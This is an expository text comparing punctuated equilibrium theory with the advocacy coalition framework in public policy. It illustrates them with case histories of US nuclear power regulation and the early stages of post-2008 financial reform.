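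They illustrate friction with Social Security, the American public pension system. Congress amended the programme in 1939, and for the next decade Presidents Roosevelt and Truman, advisory commissions and many legislators urged it to go further. Members introduced 54 bills on the subject in 1941 alone, but Congress made only two very minor adjustments during the decade. Then in 1950 it raised benefits by 77 per cent and extended coverage to many more people. Spending grew by 25 per cent in the next fiscal year and 37 per cent the year after.

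Two presidents wanted the expansion, so a lack of powerful supporters can't explain the delay. But the Second World War took up much of the government's attention during those years, and its effect is hard to separate from that of Congress's rules.

### Enthusiasm and criticism

Baumgartner and Jones distinguish two kinds of attention. A "wave of enthusiasm" tends to help insiders build a policy monopoly, while a "wave of criticism" tends to break one.

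Baumgartner and Jones took the idea of enthusiasm from the economist Anthony Downs, who described in 1972 how public interest in a problem rises and falls. Experts worry about a problem before anyone else notices it. The public then discovers it with alarm and expects a quick solution. Later people realise what the solution would cost, lose heart and turn to something else. Downs doubted that the public stayed interested long enough to get much done. But while enthusiasm lasts, politicians set up agencies and programmes to promote the solution, often with hardly anyone speaking against it. When the public loses interest, the specialists are left in charge of the details, with a favourable image and an official mandate. American nuclear power and the pesticide programmes after the Second World War both began this way. Critics of pesticides needed about ten years to break down the arrangements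 that the enthusiasm had produced.

Criticism works against the insiders, in the way Schattschneider described. Rising press coverage may therefore help or hurt an industry, depending on its tone, and researchers can't tell which by counting articles alone. Criticism can also lead back to enthusiasm. Reformers who break a monopoly usually offer a remedy, and if the public welcomes it and then stops paying attention, the people who run it may become the next closed community.

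### Focusing events

A focusing event is a sudden event, such as a disaster or scandal, that draws wide attention to a problem. John Kingdon made the term familiar, and Thomas Birkland studied such events systematically in *After Disaster* (1997). Birkland defined them as sudden, fairly rare and harmful events that the public and policymakers learn of at almost the same time. An observer can check these features before knowing what follows. Without such a definition, researchers will tend to notice only the disasters that led to reform.

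An event may draw attention to a problem while adding little new information about it. By the autumn of 2003, the Red Cross had reported abuses of detainees in several prisons in Iraq, and soldiers and relatives of military police had also raised concerns. Jones and Baumgartner observe that these warnings had little effect until CBS News broadcast photographs from Abu Ghraib prison in the spring of 2004. The issue then dominated debate in Congress for days, but much of the attention was on one prison rather than on general policy.

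Baumgartner and Jones argue that focusing events matter mainly because they change people's estimates of who else is ready to act. After the 1999 high school shooting in Littleton, Colorado, supporters of gun control mobilised and their opponents went quiet, but Congress passed no major gun control law in response.

Most focusing events lead to nothing, and Kingdon's theory suggests why. He argued that major change needs a recognised problem, a ready proposal and favourable political conditions at the same time, which he called a window of opportunity. A disaster may supply only the problem. Kingdon also distinguished the issues that leaders are paying attention to from the smaller number up for an active decision, and an issue can get leaders' attention without ever coming up for a decision.

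The threshold example adds another reason. Suppose a disaster adds 2 units of pressure for one year only. If it happens in year 1, the total is 3 and reform still comes in year 5. If it happens in year 3, the total reaches 5 and reform comes at once. People would remember the year 3 disaster as the cause of the reform, although the same disaster in year 1 would have had no effect on policy.

Large policy changes can also happen without a disaster. The 1996 law that replaced the main American welfare programme for poor families followed years of argument that welfare discouraged work. The Nixon administration had used the same argument in its own proposals more than two decades earlier, and Jones and Baumgartner find no new information that explains its revival. The 1994 election, in which Republicans won both houses of Congress, probably mattered too.

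To compare the influence of elections with that of new issues, Jones and Baumgartner listed the 576 most important federal laws passed between 1948 and 1998. Congress passed 280 of them in the first year after a congressional election and 296 in the second. They expected more of the laws to pass in the first year if elections were the main cause. This is a rough test, because a new majority may need more than a year to pass its bills.

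### Lock-in

Public attention fades, and insiders who have lost a public fight can wait for that to happen. A policy change outlasts the attention if its supporters achieve lock-in while the public is still paying attention, which means creating new laws, agencies, rights or insiders that make the change hard to reverse.

A new agency has its own staff and a duty to consider particular kinds of information. Baumgartner and Jones note that the EPA looks at issues differently from the Small Business Administration, the federal agency that supports small firms. EPA staff keep raising the issue of pollution even when no journalist is interested in it. A group with the legal right to sue can also act without broad public support, because it needs only a case and a court willing to hear it.

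Changes of jurisdiction force the old insiders to share authority. To restore their monopoly, they would have to take power away from a committee or agency that now has it. Breaking the monopoly also brings in permanent new insiders, because groups that gain a recognised place during the fight can hire specialists, learn the procedures and keep participating.

Friction now protects the reform, because opponents need both houses of Congress and usually the president to repeal a law, just as its supporters did to pass it. In the threshold example, opponents would have to build up 5 units of pressure of their own.

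Federal crime policy kept changing after attention to crime had faded. In the late 1960s, press coverage of crime, congressional hearings and public concern all rose together while riots spread through American cities. Congress passed a major crime law in 1968. The three measures of attention then diverged, but federal spending on crime and justice doubled in real terms between 1969 and 1972. Baumgartner and colleagues say they cannot tell which kind of attention was the main cause, because each increased the others.

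Funding seems to be less durable than law. Federal energy funding shot up after the oil embargoes of the 1970s and later fell to a fraction of its early level. Congress votes on much of its spending every year, whereas a statute or a right to sue normally stays in force until someone repeals it or a court strikes it down. This may help explain why Pepper Culpepper expects businesses to gradually undo many of the gains that follow a scandal. A new agency can also help bring about the next break, because politicians usually give it a mandate to deal with one side of a complicated problem, and later critics can campaign on the sides it leaves out.

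### Explaining breaks only afterwards

The theory can seem to fit any history, because it attributes stable policy to friction and sudden change to pressure that has passed the threshold. Baumgartner and colleagues largely concede this, writing that "we cannot foresee the timing or the outcomes of the punctuations". Jones and Baumgartner compare the problem to predicting hurricanes, since meteorologists understand how a warm patch of ocean becomes a storm but can't say which patch will.

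They reply that the theory predicts the overall pattern of change. Across many policies and years, there should be many tiny changes, few moderate ones, and more very large ones than a bell curve would have. The pattern should be stronger for decisions that face more friction. These predictions could have proved wrong, but budget records broadly support them.

But the pattern is weak evidence for the spiral of images and venues, because a sudden, large budget change doesn't show that anyone attacked a policy's image or found a new venue. Jones and Baumgartner themselves name three processes that could each produce the pattern: people copying one another, officials searching for options under tightening constraints, and friction.

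That evidence has to come from case histories, especially from the order of events. If the theory is right, the monopoly's image should worsen and new venues should take up the issue before the policy changes. A monopoly that collapsed with its image intact and no new venue involved would count against the theory. If bad publicity usually came only after the policy changed, it would look like a result of the change rather than a cause.

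Researchers also need a measure of pressure that doesn't depend on the jump, such as the number of bills or formal complaints. The number of Social Security bills fell from 54 in 1941 to 17 in 1943, so by that measure the pressure to expand the program did not simply build up as it does in the example.

Campaigners can't use the theory to predict when an opportunity will come, but it gives them a reason to prepare in advance by having a proposal ready and knowing which venue could adopt it.

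## The advocacy coalition framework as a rival theory

In the advocacy coalition framework, a rival theory that Paul Sabatier and Hank Jenkins-Smith developed in the 1980s, advocates need much more than a ready proposal and venue. A disaster or an election only creates an opening. Policy changes direction if an organised coalition, usually a rival of the one in charge, can exploit that opening, and such a coalition tends to take years to build.

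An advocacy coalition is a set of people from different organisations who share policy beliefs and act together over years. Weible and Nohrstedt (2012), in *The advocacy coalition framework*, write that members can include officials, company staff, campaigners, scientists and journalists. Two officials in the same agency may therefore belong to opposing coalitions, a possibility the iron triangle model leaves out.

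### The beliefs that hold a coalition together

Sabatier and Jenkins-Smith assumed that people can't take in everything about a complicated field, so they filter it through what they already believe. Their framework divides these beliefs into three levels. Deep core beliefs are general values, such as how far the state should restrain business. Policy core beliefs apply to the whole policy field. In a hypothetical dispute over ferry safety, one might be that ferry companies should inspect their own ships. Secondary beliefs are about details, such as how often inspections should take place.

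Deep core beliefs hardly ever change, and policy core beliefs change slowly. People give up secondary beliefs most readily, often to protect the others. A ferry company's allies might accept an extra inspection every year to avoid admitting that companies shouldn't inspect themselves.

Shared policy core beliefs hold a coalition together. Because these beliefs change slowly, Sabatier and Jenkins-Smith expected allies and opponents in a major controversy to stay much the same for a decade or so. Fear also holds a coalition together. People remember losses more than gains and come to exaggerate their opponents' power and malice, which Sabatier and his colleagues called the "devil shift". Each side then overestimates what it would lose by doing nothing.

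Stable coalitions are hard to reconcile with Schattschneider's displacement of conflicts, in which a new dispute changes who is allied with whom. The evidence doesn't settle the matter, since Weible and Nohrstedt report that researchers have found both stability and defection. Most fields have between one and five coalitions. Where one coalition dominates and its opponents are disorganised or absent, the field looks much like a closed policy community.

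Critics have long argued that researchers who use the framework pay too little attention to self-interest. *Advocacy Coalition Framework, self-interest and policy change in German munitions policy* (Pechmann and Hinkel, 2026) adds the concept of "material beliefs" to cover people who are in a dispute for their own benefit. The criticism matters for any regulated industry. A ferry company that opposes outside inspection because of the cost might change sides if the government paid for the inspections, whereas a company that opposed them on principle would not.

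### Four routes to major change

In this framework, a policy change is major if it alters the policy core, for example by taking inspection away from the ferry companies, and minor if it alters only secondary matters. Sabatier and Jenkins-Smith originally held that major change required a shock from outside the subsystem, such as a recession or a change of government. In 2007, Sabatier and Christopher Weible expanded the framework to include four routes to major change.

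An outside shock can shift money, public support or legal authority from one coalition to another. A shock inside the subsystem, such as a ferry sinking, can do the same, but people are more likely to blame the insiders because the insiders had some control over what happened.

Learning means a lasting change in what people believe or intend, as a result of experience. Opponents are most likely to learn from each other when the conflict between them is moderate. With too little conflict they focus on other things, and with too much they concentrate on defending themselves. Good quantitative data should help, and so should a professional forum prestigious enough that both sides have to attend. Learning among allies mostly reinforces what they already think. Learning does not always change policy. Plümer's *When does policy learning lead to policy change?* describes a pathway in which people's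 beliefs change but their policy preferences and the policy itself do not.

The remaining route is a negotiated agreement. Its most important condition is a "hurting stalemate", in which both coalitions find the present policy unacceptable and neither has another venue to try. Venue shopping and negotiation therefore work against each other, because a coalition with a promising court case has less reason to compromise.

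None of the four routes guarantees a change. Sabatier and Jenkins-Smith also expected the core of a policy to survive as long as the coalition that introduced it stayed in power, unless a higher level of government imposed a change. Weible and Nohrstedt concede that how a coalition exploits an opening is "largely unknown" in theory. They list resources that should matter, including legal authority, public opinion, information, money, leadership and supporters the coalition can call on, but the list does not explain how a coalition uses them to win. Baumgartner and Jones's account of attention spreading from one venue to another is more specific on this point.

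### The two theories on one dispute

Suppose that for thirty years a few transport officials, three ferry companies and an association of ship surveyors have set a country's ferry rules and let the companies inspect their own ships. Then a ferry sinks, and two years later parliament creates an independent inspectorate. The two theories explain the reform differently.

| | Punctuated equilibrium | Advocacy coalition framework |
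|---|---|---|
| Who acts | Critics who draw in people and public bodies with no previous interest in ferries | A coalition, perhaps of the seafarers' union, island councils and some marine engineers, that opposed self-inspection long before the sinking |
| What moves first | The image of ferries, from a lifeline for the islands to a danger to passengers, and then the venue | The resources of the rival coalition, or the beliefs of people in either coalition |
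| How long it takes | Decades of quiet, then a year or two of rapid change | A decade or more of organised disagreement, which may end quickly after a shock or slowly through learning |
| Favourable evidence | Worse press and new inquiries come before the reform, and many of the reformers are newcomers | The same people made the same case for years, and they gained allies, money or office before the reform |

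A reform like this would probably fit each theory in part. The American environmental groups of the late 1960s fit both, because they were already organised when they turned to Congress.

Cases with only one of the two ingredients are more informative. Suppose each province sets its own ferry rules. In one province, the sinking causes an outcry and a parliamentary inquiry, but nobody had organised against self-inspection beforehand. Baumgartner and Jones's theory allows for major reform in this case. Under Sabatier and Jenkins-Smith's theory, officials are more likely to hold a review, order more life jackets and keep self-inspection. In another province, hardly anyone notices the sinking, but a rival coalition has spent twelve years collecting inspection data. If that province ends self-inspection after quiet talks between the two coalitions, publicity can't be the explanation.

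The two theories differ mainly on whether publicity and new venues can break a closed group by themselves or only when a rival coalition already exists. This difference is easy to blur because an outcry can produce a coalition within weeks, and a researcher who looks hard enough will find a few earlier critics in almost any field. A fair test needs records of any cooperation before the shock, such as joint submissions or shared staff, and a threshold set in advance for how much cooperation counts as a coalition.

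The choice of theory affects how campaigners spend their time. In a handout on six theories for advocates, Organizational Research Services matches punctuated equilibrium to campaigners who want large-scale change and are good at media work, and coalition theory to times when a sympathetic administration is in office. This is sensible about when a coalition can win, but if Sabatier and Jenkins-Smith are right, campaigners have to build the coalition during the years under an unsympathetic administration.

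### What the reviews found

*Themes and Variations* (Weible, Sabatier and McQueen, 2009) reviewed 80 applications of the framework from its first two decades. *There and Back Again* (Pierce, Peterson and colleagues, 2017) found 161 more from 2007 to 2014, by first authors in 25 countries. Environment and energy was the most common subject, and most of the work was qualitative.

*Policy Change* (2017), a companion review, covers the 67 of these articles that dealt with policy change. Together they describe 148 policy processes. Knowt's *Policy Change*, a set of anonymous study notes on that review, gives the detailed counts. Policy changed in 131 processes and stayed the same in 17. The table shows how often researchers identified each route among the 131 changes, including change imposed from above, which the review counted as a fifth route.

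| Route | Changes with this route | Changes with only this route |
|---|---:|---:|
| Outside shock | 78 | 20 |
| Learning | 73 | 16 |
| Negotiated agreement | 41 | 13 |
| Imposed by a higher authority | 20 | 2 |
| Shock inside the subsystem | 13 | 1 |

Another 71 changes had more than one route, most often an outside shock together with learning, and eight had none.

Shocks inside the subsystem are surprisingly rare, given how much campaigners hope to gain from a scandal or an accident in their own field. This may be partly because of how researchers classify events.

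The counts weigh against the framework's original claim that major change needs an outside shock. Researchers labelled 28 of the changes as major, and ten of those involved no outside shock that they identified. The weaker idea, that outside shocks go with major change and learning with minor change, has little more support. Outside shocks appeared in 64 per cent of major changes and 60 per cent of all changes, while learning appeared in 60 per cent of minor changes and 56 per cent of all changes. These differences are negligible in samples of 28 major and 20 minor changes. The hurting stalemate, supposedly the chief condition for negotiation, appeared in only 12 of the 41 negotiated changes.

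The review can't be used to choose between the framework and punctuated equilibrium. The reviewers left out public attention and changes in the government's agenda, which Baumgartner and Jones consider decisive, because they assumed that every policy change involves them. Researchers reported that a minority coalition had mobilised in 81 of the 131 changes and that a venue had opened or closed in only 29. This seems to favour the framework, but the researchers were applying a theory of coalitions and so were bound to look for them.

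The evidence also has more basic weaknesses. With only 17 cases of no change, it is hard to tell how often a shock has no effect, and a theory in which shocks are never sufficient needs many such cases. Nearly two-thirds of the changes were not labelled major or minor, although the main hypotheses are about major change. *Policy Change* itself reports that researchers used many of the framework's concepts infrequently, and it identifies threats to the validity of key ones. The hypothesis has also become harder to refute as the list of routes to change has grown, because almost any reform follows a shock, some learning or a negotiation. The applications show that the framework is useful for describing policy disputes, but they are weak evidence that it explains the outcomes.

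### Fields too new to have coalitions

The framework grew out of long-running disputes, but AI policy is recent. Ingold, Wiedemann and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Beliefs and Coordination in Nascent Policy Subsystems*, give three signs of a "nascent" subsystem: the issue or its framing is new, little or no policy exists on it, and nobody is sure which level of government should handle it. Earlier studies of such fields could not confirm some of the framework's key assumptions. People new to an issue have unsettled beliefs, so they may choose partners based on trust, a shared opponent or a need for resources.

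Coalitions can also form much faster than the usual estimate of up to a decade. Garic and Leifeld (2025), in *A Three-Stage Model of the Maturation of Nascent Policy Subsystems*, studied the British debate over COVID-19 in 415 newspaper articles from March and October–November 2020. They used discourse network analysis, which links actors who publicly take the same positions on proposals. At first most organisations formed one large network that crossed party lines, while a few interest groups on the edge defended their own industries. The network then split over which solutions worked best, and the pieces later combined into two opposing coalitions. This took about eight months, but few other issues resemble that emergency.

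If AI policy develops similarly, there may be a short early period in which alliances are still open. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, found signs of such a period in American state legislatures. They surveyed 129 legislators in 44 states in late 2021 and early 2022, and studied debates over AI laws passed in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois between 2019 and 2022. Neither party yet owned the issue. Sponsors of bills could call on academics whom both parties respected, and could attach the new issue to whichever existing policy field had the friendliest politics, which the paper calls "subsystem shopping". These openings narrowed as lobbyists coordinated better and legislators moved on to stronger rules.

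States passed AI laws before settled coalitions existed. Sabatier and Jenkins-Smith's claim is about overturning an established policy, and these states had none to overturn, so this doesn't refute it. The survey had a response rate of about 2 per cent. The case studies covered only bills that became law, so they can't show how often the same tactics failed.

### Mapping the coalitions in AI policy

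Few published studies seem to map coalitions in AI policy, and several of them are conference papers. Müller-Perron (2025) and a co-author coded beliefs, resources and strategies to identify two rival coalitions in the federal government under President Biden, the "innovation regulationists", who wanted minimal rules, and the "ethical regulationists", who wanted stricter ones. The two researchers conclude that the innovation side prevailed, which would explain why the United States adopted so few binding rules. If they are right, a rival coalition already exists at the federal level but lacks an opening or the resources to use one.

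Other researchers have worked from public statements. In *Defining artificial intelligence as a policy problem*, Lemke, Trein and Varone analysed 6,421 statements to see how participants in German politics defined the problem. *The Dragon's Global AI Dream* (2025) applies discourse network analysis to Chinese news coverage from 2013 onwards to trace how technology companies and civic groups formed coalitions and influenced China's part in global AI governance. Lake's master's thesis, *What Survives Legalisation?* (2026), compares what stakeholders told the European Commission in its 2020 consultation with the AI Act that the European Union adopted in 2024.

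Public statements show what people believe, but members of a coalition also have to coordinate. Two AI companies or campaign groups that say similar things may never have spoken to each other. Garic and Leifeld defend the method by arguing that maps of beliefs generally resemble maps of cooperation. Ingold and colleagues expect that resemblance to be weakest in new fields, where people often work with partners who don't share their beliefs.

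Simulation is a newer method. In *GPS-Bench* (2026), AI agents play companies and governments and propose joint action on particular laws and programmes. In one run they made 74 proposals and reached seven mutual agreements, including one between the simulated Anthropic and OpenAI over SB 1047, a California AI safety bill. In another exercise, none of 77 coalitions crossed the US-China divide. After the researchers told the agents to try, 37 of 72 did. These results are model-generated guesses about who would cooperate on a single measure, so they can suggest where to look for a coalition but can't show that one exists.

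The industry's critics may all want stricter rules and still not form one coalition. *Between Fundamental Rights and Existential Risks* (Fenner 2026) shows that civil society groups working on the EU's AI Act competed to define which risks mattered and what regulation should do about them. Beliefs about what the problem is belong to the policy core, so this division goes deeper than the disagreements over details that are normal among allies. Groups divided at that level could respond to the same scandal by demanding different laws.

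## Case history: nuclear power in the United States

Baumgartner and Jones developed their theory most fully in their study of American nuclear power. For more than twenty years after the Second World War, a federal agency, a congressional committee and the companies that built and bought reactors controlled nuclear power policy with little interference. By 1980 the agency and the committee no longer existed, and utilities had stopped ordering reactors.

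### The agency, the committee and the industry

Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in 1946, mainly to take charge of nuclear weapons. A 1954 law let private companies own reactors and required the AEC to both encourage and regulate the new industry. Walker (1997), a historian of nuclear regulation, notes that the AEC was mainly responsible for protecting the public from civilian reactors until 1975. But it put most of its effort into developing weapons and promoting nuclear power.

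The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, drawn from both houses of Congress, oversaw the AEC. According to a 1982 article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, this "aggressive and expansionist" committee dominated the whole programme from 1947 until the mid-1970s, and the public learned of many basic decisions only afterwards. The committee could also block proposals from the White House and the armed forces. The AEC came to rely on the committee for protection against presidents, especially over budgets, according to the trade journal POWER Magazine.

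An outsider with a complaint had few other places in Congress to take it. Elizabeth Hogan, who later co-wrote a book attacking reactor safety, testified at the committee's 1967 licensing hearings and then wrote it a letter. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1967) forwarded the letter to the AEC's chairman, Glenn Seaborg, and asked for the agency's comments. This was normal procedure, but it let the agency she was criticising assess her criticism. In the early 1970s the committee also published a pamphlet of nuclear information, on the grounds that the 1954 law called for spreading such information to encourage industrial progress.

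An extremely favourable image of nuclear power protected the arrangement. In the 1950s, Americans heard that reactors would make electricity "too cheap to meter". *Punctuated Equilibrium* lists other supposed benefits, including jobs, cleaner air and less need for imported oil. Advocates of nuclear expansion wrote most of the early cost studies, which underestimated the engineering problems. Few people outside the field knew enough to challenge these studies.

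The *Bulletin* article points out that because the joint committee exercised its power largely outside legislation, no law ever committed the country to nuclear power as its main source of electricity. The insiders had locked in very little, and their informal authority would weaken greatly once others in Congress took an interest.

### How the monopoly came apart

Some of the first damaging critics worked for the AEC. From 1969, John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin, scientists at its Livermore laboratory, argued that the AEC should cut the permitted radiation dose by 90 percent. Other specialists doubted the emergency cooling system, which is supposed to keep a reactor's core from melting if it loses its normal cooling water. The AEC relied on computer models of the system and never completed an experimental test, as the Federation of American Scientists complained in its newsletter (FAS 1975).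 Scientists from the AEC's own laboratories testified to their doubts at its hearings on the system in 1972 and 1973.

By then local residents and environmental groups were opposing reactors at the public hearings that the AEC had to hold before licensing them. Opponents challenged 73 per cent of the licence applications filed between 1970 and 1972, according to *Competitive Nuclear Energy Investment*, a paper from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank that favours nuclear power. The dissenting scientists were valuable to these groups because the AEC couldn't easily dismiss its own experts as unqualified.

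In 1971 opponents won a federal appeals court case about the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland. The National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 required federal agencies to consider the environmental effects of their decisions, but the AEC planned to consider them at licensing hearings only if somebody raised them. The court ruled that the AEC had to assess the effects itself. Opponents could now sue over an inadequate assessment, and *Punctuated Equilibrium* notes that the courts also applied the law to licensing decisions the AEC had already made.

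Many members of Congress felt that the joint committee told them too little. A 1974 bill required the committee's members to report to their own houses every year. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) did not object, but told the White House that the committee already received a "wealth of information" and held numerous public hearings. Other committees were not satisfied. In 1975, for example, Representative Morris Udall held hearings on nuclear power in a subcommittee that had no special tie to the AEC.

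Congress had already voted in 1974 to break up the AEC. The new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over regulation, and a separate energy research agency took over promotion and development. *United States Civilian Nuclear Power Policy, 1954-1984* (Holl, Anders and Buck, 1986) places this law after both the Calvert Cliffs decision and the oil embargo of 1973. The embargo gave Congress a reason for the break-up that had nothing to do with safety. A history quoted on the blog Atomic Insights describes supporters of rival energy sources joining the AEC's critics during the shortages, and many people wanted one agency to cover every kind of energy. In 1977 Congress also abolished the joint committee and divided its work among several ordinary committees.

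The general public was slower to turn against the industry. Baumgartner and Jones write that by about 1975 Americans were firmly convinced that nuclear power was dangerous, but votes from the period suggest otherwise. In June 1976 Californians rejected a ballot measure to restrict reactors by about two to one, and voters in six other states rejected similar measures that November. The California legislature had passed a milder law, which barred new reactors until the federal government approved a way to dispose of their waste. Critics were therefore winning in courts, committees and a state legislature while losing statewide votes. This fits Baumgartner and Jones's emphasis on venues better than it fits Schattschneider's picture of a crowd overwhelming the original contestants.

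On 28 March 1979, part of the core melted at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. In *Three Mile Island* (2019), Walker calls the accident the most important event in fifty years of American nuclear regulation. It fixed nuclear power in the public's mind as a dangerous technology, but by then the AEC and the joint committee had been abolished.

### What moved first

To trace the change, Baumgartner and Jones coded decades of entries in the *Readers' Guide*, an index of American magazines, along with *New York Times* coverage, congressional hearings, regulatory data and share prices. They deliberately kept the analysis simple and relied on trends. The table shows the press and congressional trends beside the figures for licensing and reactor orders.

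| Measure | Earlier position | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Licence applications | Little opposition for most of the 1960s | Opponents challenged 73 per cent of those filed in 1970–72 |
| Press coverage | Mostly favourable | Volume rose, and negative articles began to outnumber positive ones by the 1970s |
| Congressional hearings | Mainly one friendly committee | More committees and a more critical tone in the 1970s |
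| Reactor orders | About 40 in 1973, a record | Four in 1975, and none between 1979 and the 2000s |

Dissent among experts came first, then critical press coverage, and then action in new venues. Reactor orders fell last, though still well before the accident at Three Mile Island. The accident therefore can't have caused the fall in orders, but it may have prevented a recovery, and it added to the cost of reactors already under construction.

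The rise in critical hearings did not mean that insiders had changed their minds. Lichter, a political scientist writing in 1983, agreed that hearings had multiplied and become harsher, but warned against concluding that decision-makers were as wary of reactors as the public was. A committee can remain as friendly to an industry as ever and still lose its power to decide. In *The Destruction of Issue Monopolies in Congress*, an article first printed in 1993, Jones, Baumgartner and Talbert (2013) explain why earlier research on committees could miss this kind of change. That research compared committees at a single time, whereas they followed issues over the years to see who gained and lost control of them.

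### Costs and demand

Many economists would attribute the fall in reactor orders to slower growth in electricity demand rather than to the critics. Before 1973, American electricity use grew by about 7 per cent a year, which doubles demand in a decade. In 1974 it hardly grew. A reactor took up to ten years to plan and build, so a small change in the forecast had a large effect on orders. A utility supplying 100 units of electricity would need 97 more after ten years of 7 per cent growth. At 3 per cent it would need only 34 more, and could cancel about two-thirds of its planned expansion. Utilities also cancelled coal-fired plants in these years, although coal's public image had not changed.

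The timing of the orders also favours this explanation. Utilities ordered a record number of reactors in 1973, two years after the Calvert Cliffs decision and after press coverage had turned negative. Orders collapsed once electricity demand stopped growing. Nivola (2016), of the Brookings Institution, notes that many other countries also paused construction, and thinks the American halt had to do with basic economics and "not just political obstacles".

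Costs are much harder to separate from politics, because critics who win stricter safety rules and longer hearings also make reactors more expensive. Cohen, McCubbins and Rosenbluth (1995) compared the United States with Japan. According to Wikisum's *The political economy of nuclear power*, they concluded that American construction cost more because the United States had more veto players, meaning people or bodies able to block a decision. Japan kept building while American development declined. Pielke's *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* (2026) compares 91 American reactors with 66 French ones and argues that policy choices raised American costs. Benson's *The Subnational Political Economy of Power Plants* (2019) uses a worldwide sample and finds that the economics of nuclear plants are sensitive to how much power local governments have. It finds the same for coal and hydroelectric plants,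 so the effect isn't limited to plants that raise fears of radiation.

These comparisons make it likely that politics raised costs, but they can't show by how much. France also had a single state-owned utility that built standard designs in series, and would probably have built more cheaply even with stronger local opposition.

Later events in the United States partly support the economists. In 2005 Congress offered new subsidies, and utilities started four reactors. AIER (2026), a free-market think tank, reports that they abandoned two during construction and finished the others in 2023 and 2024, after long delays and large cost overruns. Reactors remained expensive even with friendlier politics. But the builders still had to satisfy a regulatory system that had grown out of the earlier conflict, so the high costs may partly reflect that conflict.

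The two explanations compete only over why construction stopped. Slower growth in demand probably accounts for much of the sudden fall in orders after 1973, and the wider conflict probably accounts for some of the rise in costs. Neither demand nor costs can explain why a court made the AEC assess environmental effects in 1971, or why opponents were challenging most applications while orders were still rising. Baumgartner and Jones's theory is mainly about the policy monopoly, which was in serious trouble before the market was.

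### A less complete collapse

Pesticide policy had a similar start. Two large insect eradication campaigns failed badly in 1957, and in 1959 federal officials stopped the sale of contaminated cranberries just before Thanksgiving. By the late 1960s environmental groups had found allies in Congress, the courts and several agencies. In 1970 the new Environmental Protection Agency took over the registration of pesticides from the Department of Agriculture, and in 1972 it banned most uses of DDT.

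Baumgartner and Jones count this as another broken monopoly, and at the agency level it was. But the agriculture committees of both houses kept their authority over the main pesticide law, so farm-state legislators continued to write the rules that the new agency enforced. The Agriculture Department estimated that farmers' use of pesticides on the main crops roughly tripled between 1960 and 1981. The industry lost its old regulator and particular products, but it kept its market and its allies in Congress. Farmers also buy pesticides every season, whereas a utility must commit money to a reactor for decades and can be deterred by a few years of uncertainty.

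Baumgartner and Jones picked nuclear power partly because its collapse was so dramatic. One such case is enough to show that a rich industry with government backing can lose control of its field, and it can also show the order in which things happened. But finding out how often bad publicity and new venues bring down a monopoly would require counting the monopolies that survived them. If ten industries went through the same troubles and two collapsed, a study of only those two would suggest that such troubles always bring down a monopoly.

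Other researchers have tested the theory on different parts of nuclear policy. *Point Predictions and the Punctuated Equilibrium Theory*, a 2015 article, links decisive changes in American nuclear budgets to attention from Congress and the president. *Nuclear Energy* (2006) applies the theory to Britain, where the industry also rose and fell, and finds some support for it but also weaknesses. These studies add to the evidence that attention matters, but they also cover nuclear power and don't provide the missing cases of closed policy communities that survived.

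### What remains of the reforms in 2026

The reforms of the 1970s lasted half a century, and the federal government is now rewriting many of the rules that followed from them. On 23 May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300 on reforming the NRC. Law360's *NRC Targets Red Tape In Broad Overhaul Of Reactor Regs* describes the order as directing the agency to refocus on encouraging new nuclear power, a job Congress meant to take from the regulator when it broke up the AEC.

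The first major change to reactor rules under the order became final in October 2026. According to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026), companies applying for a commercial licence can now use analyses and test data from demonstration reactors run under the Energy and War Departments. Findings from the Energy Department, which inherited the AEC's promotional work, can therefore support applications to the NRC, which inherited its regulatory work. Applicants must still meet the NRC's requirements and identify any differences between their reactor and the demonstration reactor that could affect safety.

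In November the NRC also narrowed the role of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a body of independent experts that Congress established by statute. Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026) explains that the committee will concentrate on novel designs and issues important to safety. Its chairman supports the change. The NRC has also proposed a 553-page overhaul of licensing. Patel's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (2026) suggests that it may be the most consequential in a generation.

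The parts that Congress wrote into law have changed least so far. The NRC is still separate from the department that promotes reactors, and the expert committee still exists. The agency's own procedures have been easier to change, because the president can press for new ones without a vote in Congress.

Opponents can still contest a licence, but they have less time. Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026) reports that hearings, which often took years, should now finish in about a year in most cases and in roughly six months in the simplest. They will also begin before the NRC's staff have completed their technical review. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, says the rule preserves public participation, but a shorter hearing leaves objectors less time to find the kind of outside allies that opponents found in the 1970s.

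## Case history: financial regulation after the 2008 crisis

The financial crisis struck before critics of American financial policy had found new venues, whereas critics of nuclear power had found theirs years before the accident at Three Mile Island. When the investment bank Lehman Brothers went bankrupt in September 2008 and credit markets around the world froze, the people who had run financial policy for decades were still running it.

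### The financial policy elite

*The Two-Tiered Politics of Financial Reform in the United States* (Woolley and Ziegler, 2011) describes a "financial policy elite" that closely tied Wall Street's largest firms to Washington, above all to the Treasury and the Federal Reserve, the central bank. Other agencies each supervised one segment of the industry, and the firms in that segment gave their regulator political support. The elite's members had great faith in the stabilising force of markets. This faith mattered most for derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate, the price of oil or the chance that a borrower will default. The accepted view was that derivatives spread risk to the firms best able to bear it.

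The elite also handled emergencies in its own way. When the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management nearly collapsed in 1998, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York called in the heads of about a dozen firms, and over a weekend they agreed to take a 90 per cent stake in the fund. Ten years later, senior officials who knew that rescue well tried and failed to arrange a similar one for Lehman Brothers.

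Also in 1998, Brooksley Born tried to change derivatives policy from inside the community. She chaired the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), a small agency that regulated futures markets, and proposed that it also regulate derivatives that firms traded privately with one another. The Treasury secretary, Robert Rubin, and the Fed's chairman, Alan Greenspan, opposed her. In 2000 Congress barred federal agencies from regulating these markets. Pagliari (2018), in *The Second Half*, notes that the ban became law as part of an 11,000-page spending bill. Born had an official position and a case that looked much stronger after 2008, but hardly anyone outside the field was paying attention.

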